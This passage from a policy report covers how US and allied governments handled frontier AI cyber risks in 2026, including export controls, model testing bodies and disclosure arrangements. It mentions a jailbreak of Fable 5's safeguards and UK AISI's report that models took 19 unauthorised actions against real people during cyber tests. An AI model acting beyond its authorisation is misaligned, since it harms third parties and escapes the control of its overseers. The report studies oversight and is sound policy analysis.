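Lutnick acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

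Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 of the regulations covers exports for military intelligence use by certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals of every country, including allies, and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process the law requires.

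Neither provision settles whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A company clearly exports a model if it sends the weights (the trained parameters) abroad. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco gave a French colleague there the weights of a controlled model, that would probably be a deemed export to France. But a customer in Paris who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the servers.

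The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the mere possibility of copying has not been enough to trigger the deemed-export rule in the past, since the rule leaves out the machine-readable form of ordinary software even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

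Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, but under a different legal theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include software for cyberattacks. Some of a model's answers might therefore be controlled technology. This theory supports an order to block dangerous answers much better than it supports a ban on all use by foreigners, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because existing controls had not traditionally covered online software services.

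A rule issued in January 2025 controlled model weights directly. The administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, but National Law Review found that no official document had removed it from the regulations, so the department could start enforcing it again without a new rulemaking. Enforcing it would not settle the dispute either, because a control on weights does not cover customers who only receive a model's answers.

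The published texts better support the argument that remote use is not an export. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, made that argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, so it never asked a court to decide the question.

### Urgency and arbitrariness

Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. If the jailbreak had exposed them, attackers could have done lasting damage in the months that an ordinary rulemaking takes, whereas the government could restore access at any time. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the model had to stay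 locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or been a disproportionate response.

These reasons justify briefly pausing public access to Fable 5 while experts examined the jailbreak. They are a weaker case for Lutnick's order, which also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to defend software, even though the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the information Amazon's researchers had obtained was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

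Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes two standards that account for much of the disagreement. Under the first, a government considers how much a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under the second, it restricts any model that has a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's comparison suggests that the jailbreak added little by the first standard. Fable 5 would qualify for control under the second, but so would many other models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those with comparable cyber skills.

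Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but it called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because no formal tests or agreed thresholds supported it. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by law. The published evidence neither confirms nor rules out a political motive, which some critics suspected because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order.

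A better procedure would have made the motive matter less. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies. In this case a proportionate remedy proved feasible, since Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique in less than three weeks.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

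While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to ensure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

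OpenAI had already shown the government what the model could do. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one benchmark of exploit development while producing a third as much text. In tests on two web browsers, it found vulnerabilities and some components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical" for cyber skills. The company said it was releasing the model in stages partly because benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

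*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, with about 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and objected to making it the normal procedure, saying it kept useful tools from cyber defenders and others. The company hoped to release the model more widely within weeks, and the limits did apply only to the initial release. The public record does not show which test results, if any, persuaded the government to accept a wider release.

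OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) sees the preview as proof that the supposedly voluntary testing scheme had become a system of prior approval. The order against Anthropic two weeks earlier had shown what the government might do to a company that refused. That order cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, though, because OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release. The administration reportedly completed its framework for such reviews in early August, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration declined to publish it. Other developers therefore could not read what the government expected of them.

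### Weaknesses in cryptography, December

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects most of what people do online. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

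The government had already acted by then. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up their move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say the US post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. The agency's requests included taking stock of existing cryptography, requiring post-quantum protection in new purchases and planning to replace hardware where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also advised operators to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately.

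The NSA and two other US agencies said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. There was still reason to hurry, because adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the conversion of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Outsiders cannot test the discovery because its subject is secret, but a second government has supported the main claim. Smout's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters the discovery was valid and related to algorithms in current use. He saw no need to change Britain's 2031 target for converting the highest-priority services, and said that 70% of the country's internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption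 systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive said the internet company had received a briefing and considered the matter serious.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given the US government and industry partners advance copies of other cryptographic findings, made with Mythos Preview. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Specialists said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. The weaknesses announced on 5 December are unrelated to it.

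The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes a narrower request to confine the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. A Turkish summary of an Axios report, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, adds that the NSA also asked Google and that it is unclear which companies complied. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

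### How the evidence reached the decision-makers

| Case | Who held the evidence | Who saw it before the decision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Anthropic, which also held talks with US officials | Anthropic limited access to selected partners |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Amazon | US officials; Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence | The Commerce Department required licences, and Anthropic withdrew both models |
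| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI | The White House, which previewed the model's abilities | OpenAI limited the first release to about 20 organisations at the government's request |
| Cryptography, December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The US government | The NSA urged faster conversion, and the companies withheld their methods |

Private companies held the decisive evidence in all four cases, so the government depended on what they chose to share. Senior officials took Amazon's report seriously, but a similar finding by a less well-connected researcher might not have reached them within days, or at all.

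The December decision was easier partly because the NSA's advice made sense however serious the weaknesses proved to be. Governments already wanted to replace the older cryptography because of quantum computers, and replacement standards existed. If the discovery proved less important than the companies thought, operators would only have done necessary work sooner. The June order needed much better evidence. It took two products away from every user and was worthwhile only if the jailbreak gave attackers substantially more help than they could get elsewhere. The April tests of Mythos Preview could not establish that, because they measured what a model could do when testers directed it to attack, and the dispute was about what Fable 5's safeguards let through.

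## The government bodies that receive test results, 2023 to December 2026

Private companies supplied the evidence behind the cyber decisions of 2026, through arrangements with the government that had changed several times in three years. From October 2023 to January 2025, US developers had a legal duty to report certain test results to the Commerce Department. Since then the government has relied on voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA, an intelligence agency, the leading role in deciding which models need special review. The Commerce Department's centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it has little money and no permanent director.

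### The 2023 reporting rule and the 2024 memorandum

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Until the department wrote a technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

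The order also described these models by what they could do, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) reports that many experts found such definitions too vague. A company that cannot tell what counts might report everything to avoid liability, which would bury the important findings, or it might report nothing because it fears the law will not protect it if it does.

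The rule gave officials the companies' own results, but it did not give the government the right to test the models itself. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter. It had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Government testers needed the developers' cooperation. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is part of NIST, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not make the tests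 transparent to the public and did not cover other frontier developers.

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum that divided classified AI testing among agencies by type of weapon. The NSA was to test capabilities relevant to cyberattacks. The Energy Department was to test those relevant to nuclear and radiological weapons, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. For chemical and biological weapons, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had to plan classified tests together. The institute also ran unclassified tests and dealt with the AI companies, and it had to report its findings to the president at least once a year through the national security adviser.

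Specialist agencies had to do some of this work because it required classified information. To grade a model's answer about a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester has to know the right answer, which is often classified. When it is, the tester cannot explain the grade to the company without revealing the secret, which is presumably why Anthropic gets only high-level results from the NNSA.

### The TRAINS Taskforce and the agreements with developers

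The institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024 to bring these agencies together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as conventional military capabilities. It continued after the change of president and after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

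On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their 2024 agreements, so five developers were now giving CAISI access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and its testers can work in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies may take part in the evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

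CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement does not name the models or the subjects of the tests, so the figure does not show how thoroughly CAISI had examined any one weapons risk.

CAISI has access to a model only as long as the company allows it. It cannot demand access, insist on more time or block a release. Companies have reasons to cooperate, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions the government's national security expertise and the public trust that joint testing can build.

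Nobody in government has to act on CAISI's findings either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export order of 12 June, and that its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. The tests had little apparent influence on the decision. The Commerce Department issued the order, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, David Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

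### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to partners, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA.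 The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from this limited release, which may come well before the public one. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a licensing requirement.

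The NSA knows far more about attacking and defending computer systems than most civilian agencies do. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model meets secret criteria. It adds that foreign governments may object if their countries' developers send models to a US intelligence agency.

Thirty days is long enough for automated benchmarks, agent tasks and expert probing, but too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order could leave gaps if the review is too short, if major developers decline to take part, or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

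The administration completed the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

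*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) outlines the framework based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies share the review. They keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets "employees" as including the developer's own. If so, the framework would temporarily restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals for regulating AI had overlooked.

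Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Tests at that stage show more accurately what customers will get, but they leave the developer little time to change the model.

The framework excludes open-weight models. It could have invited US developers to submit theirs, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have made Chinese companies do so. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

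OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. The Center for American Progress notes that, in Axios' words, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" in July for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, a phrase one would use for a licensing decision.

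Outsiders have had little success obtaining the framework. Two Democratic senators asked in October how much the industry had influenced it (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

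### Who tests for biological, chemical and nuclear risk

The benchmark in Order 14409 measures only cyber ability, so a model that gave expert help with virology but was mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. The August framework's undefined phrase "national security risks" might cover such a model, but a developer who has not seen the framework cannot know whether it does.

CAISI, which became CAISSI in the autumn, still has a wider remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Nuclear weapons are not among the examples. The centre must also coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

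| Risk | Classified testing under the 2024 memorandum | Arrangements in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | NSA | NSA leads on the classified benchmark; CAISSI leads unclassified tests |
| Biological and chemical | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute, jointly | CAISSI leads unclassified tests; Order 14409 assigns no classified ones |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Within the TRAINS Taskforce's remit; Order 14409 assigns no tests |

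There is public evidence that CAISI's biological and chemical work has continued. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of comparable US models. In October it helped produce DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, under a partnership with Scale AI that dates from February 2025, according to FedScoop. The Energy Department has the nuclear weapons specialists, and its NNSA had been testing Anthropic's models for two years before the order.

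The testers' roles are therefore fairly clear, at least in practice, but the consequences of a worrying result are much less clear. A high cyber score can lead to a designation, a 30-day review and a choice of trusted partners. Order 14409 sets out no such steps for a high biological or nuclear score, so officials would have to decide case by case who should act. Trump's memorandum of 5 June on AI in national security, NSPM-11, does not obviously add any. The Congressional Research Service describes it as mainly about giving national security staff access to frontier models and protecting data centres and AI technology.

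### The halt on publishing test results

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group.

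Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

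In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) stated that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad. Several publications had appeared by then, and another followed that month:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese open-weight model |
| 23 July | Joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 | A Chinese model, shortly before the planned release of its weights |
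| October | DualChem, published by Scale AI | A chemistry benchmark, with results from about 30 models |
| October | Practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, with the NSA and CISA | Voluntary guidance |
| 24 November | Draft NIST guidance on uplift studies | Test methods |

On 5 December, NIST's list of AI news contained no CAISI report on a particular US model from the months since the halt. The administration has not published the terms of the instruction, so it is unclear whether the instruction exempted Chinese models from the start or the administration relaxed the rule in July.

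CAISI's reports on Chinese models also contain some information about American models, which it uses for comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones, the simulated company network, while the most cyber-capable US models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved developing attacks on a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the software runs, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards.

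CAISI also combines scores from different tests on one scale, where a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks has odds of 1 to 1, so a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91%. Officials can use the scale to estimate how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, which is useful for decisions on export controls. Kimi K3's place on the scale is fairly uncertain because it is based on a single benchmark.

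There are good reasons to keep some test material secret. A detailed record of a successful break-in could help an attacker, and a benchmark such as DualChem loses its value once developers can train models on the questions. These reasons apply to tasks and transcripts much more than to scores. The Kimi K3 report gives success rates, computing limits and how the simulation was easier than a real network, without including instructions an attacker could use.

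Whether to publish the threshold for a covered frontier model is a harder question. If the NSA published it, a developer could try to make a model score just below it. But developers that work with the government can already ask whether a model qualifies, so secrecy mainly disadvantages those with less access. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that smaller developers fear customers will favour "government-approved" products.

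Publishing test results also lets other people find mistakes. When the government restricts a model on evidence that only officials have seen, neither Congress nor competing experts can check whether the tests support the decision. A sensible compromise would be to publish scores and methods for every model tested, after a delay if necessary, and keep dangerous details classified. CAISI has shown with Chinese models that this is practical, although US developers might be less willing to hand over unreleased models if they expected bad publicity.

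### CAISSI's money, leadership and ties to the White House

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months. NIST's director is now also CAISI's acting director.

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says UK AISI's funding is almost six times as large. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year on UK AISI.

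Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department. The request came after Trump announced on 4 October a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The force reports directly to Trump and Wiles, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them heads an agency that specialises in testing models for biological or nuclear risk.

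Supporters of closer ties think they could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. Even an independent testing centre is of limited use if it never reaches the people who decide. The events of June give the supporters' argument some weight, since CAISI had tested Anthropic's model but had little influence on the decision. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had a similar problem in the 1970s, when its analyses made little difference to weapons programmes run by more powerful departments.

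Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings for political reasons or to please the industry. The Brennan Center warned in June that cuts to agencies and susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result. But no law defines the centre's duties, and it has lost two directors in a year, so its staff would have little protection if they reported findings the White House disliked.

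The companies' promises do not replace government testing. Around the start of October, leading developers agreed with Trump to use "independent auditors" to check whether their systems work as intended. The administration has not explained how it will monitor this. The Associated Press points out that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

Several bills would strengthen CAISSI's position. Transformer reports that the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June, would write the centre's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. A draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have the centre license organisations that audit developers. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a civilian agency to lead. One of them, Representative Lori Trahan,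 told Fortune that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

CAISI would need more than funding to secure its independence. Congress could help more by requiring the centre to send its findings to named committees as well as to the White House, so that no single office could withhold them. A fixed term would also make the director harder to remove for an unwelcome result.

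### UK AISI and what allies may see

UK AISI cannot compel developers to cooperate either. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and it says the British government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. It has more influence than CAISI, with over three times the staff by Transformer's count. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

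Despite its close ties to decision-makers, the institute publishes results about named American models, as it did for Mythos Preview in April and May. Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Some of CAISI's testing is classified, so limits on what the developers could publish may partly explain the difference.

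UK AISI has also disclosed its own problems. Nolan reports that models carried out 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests in July. Mythos 5 carried out 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In its incident report, UK AISI explained what it had found and what it would change. Governments have an interest in publishing such problems because doing so makes the public more likely to believe their reassuring results.

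Allies may see some US results, depending on the country and the type of test. Britain is in the best position. UK AISI and its American counterpart have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, and they produced joint results on Kimi K3 within a week of its release. Britain's cyber agency also confirmed in December that the newly found cryptographic weaknesses were real, so it must have received evidence from Washington or the companies.

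Other allies mostly share testing methods. The US institute founded the international testing network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on best practice. Common methods help governments interpret one another's scores, but membership does not entitle a country to US test results or to access to unreleased American models.

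The August framework leaves even Britain's position uncertain. Sources could not tell Axios whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to the models it is best equipped to test. The benchmark is classified, and Order 14409 provides for sharing the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention allies.

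### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a more orderly way to get such findings to the people who need them. They adapted a computer security practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before telling the public. Under their scheme, anyone who discovers a dangerous AI capability, whether a developer, an outside researcher or a government tester, would report it to a single government coordinator. The coordinator would assess reports and pass important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger. Each type of risk would have a lead agency in charge of the response.

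In one of their examples, a developer finds before release that its model is unusually good at cyberattacks. The government and the developer then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something very similar with Mythos Preview in April 2026, but on its own initiative and with partners it chose. Their biological example is harder because it involves an improvement to an open-source design tool, which nobody can withdraw. The government would use the early warning to track progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

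A coordinator would have been useful in June 2026, when the finding about Fable 5 reportedly reached the government through Amazon's chief executive. A standard route would have sent it to technical staff and given Anthropic a chance to respond, but would not have stopped senior officials from ignoring the assessment. The proposal also depends on agreed criteria for judging how serious a report is.

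Two federal measures cover some of the dangers that AI tests can reveal. Order 14409 tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the discovery and repair of software vulnerabilities, but the clearinghouse has no stated role when a model is found to be good at designing pathogens. The October guidance from CAISSI, the NSA and CISA includes notifying the government among its ten voluntary practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That guidance concerns AI agents that act outside their instructions, so it would not cover a model that followed a user's instructions to help plan an attack.

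A central collection of reports about dangerous models would be an attractive target for spies. The Congressional Research Service raises this risk about the information that Order 14409 will concentrate in federal systems. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to choose the coordinator, strengthen reporting duties and pay for more testing by the US institute. The clearinghouse does not yet have such backing from Congress, and the Treasury did not specifically request money for it in its 2027 budget.

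## International weapons conventions and scientific advice on AI, 2024 to 2026

Most governments have no institute that can test a frontier model, and no right to see American or British results. For many of them, weapons treaty meetings are the obvious place to learn that a new technology matters. A test result reaches them there only if someone submits it, independent experts judge it, and a body with the power to act puts their judgement on its agenda. The chemical weapons treaty has a permanent organisation that can do all this, but the biological weapons treaty has no standing group of experts, even though far more of the public evidence about AI concerns biology.

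### The OPCW's report on AI, March 2026

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has inspectors, technical staff and a Scientific Advisory Board. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the board's 25 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Their terms rotate, and an informal regional and gender balance helps keep the board independent and legitimate.

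The OPCW sets up temporary working groups under the board to study detailed questions. The Director-General announced one on AI in July 2024, and its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared 20 months later. The group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the board, universities, and technology and chemical companies. It worked throughout 2025. The United States and the European Union helped pay for it, and China hosted one of its three full meetings, in Shanghai.

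The Director-General asked the group about AI's risks and benefits for the convention. The group's mandate listed six technical areas, including software that plans how to make a chemical, automated laboratories, and the analysis of detector data, but it did not include testing how much a chatbot helps an untrained person.

The group found that tools that speed up legitimate research could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify a toxic chemical. It listed large language models and open-source synthesis software as risks, and noted that people could cause harm through ignorance or too much trust in a model's answers as well as through malice. It recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual query patterns on synthesis platforms.

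The group also worried about automated laboratories, because they depend less on practical skill and their spread could change the signs by which inspectors recognise work on chemical weapons. Most are still in advanced research centres, but companies now sell modular equipment that people can operate remotely. In the 2025 Active Site biology trial, most novices failed at the laboratory work even though they had good equipment. That result would be less reassuring if a machine did the work.

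The group mainly advised the OPCW to keep monitoring AI. It concluded that no single assessment could remain sufficient in such a fast-moving field, and proposed periodic reviews, expert meetings and practical exercises. It also recommended that the OPCW hire data scientists and software engineers, which suggests that the staff could not yet do this work alone. Half of the 16 recommendations concern the organisation's own use of AI, from processing countries' declarations to training inspectors.

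The group heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from its own members and three from OPCW staff. Its executive summary cites no test results from AI developers or government institutes, and the group did not recommend seeking access to such results. Its closest recommendation was to form partnerships with AI developers, partly to teach them about the convention. The conclusions on misuse are therefore expert judgements about what the tools could do and include no measured estimate of how much they help.

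The group had little public evidence to use. Even Anthropic had left chemical testing to the British and American governments, and the DualChem benchmark came out seven months after the group reported. A future group would have more evidence, and the OPCW could request it through its existing board, whose advice states are used to receiving.

### Why the biological convention has no scientific board

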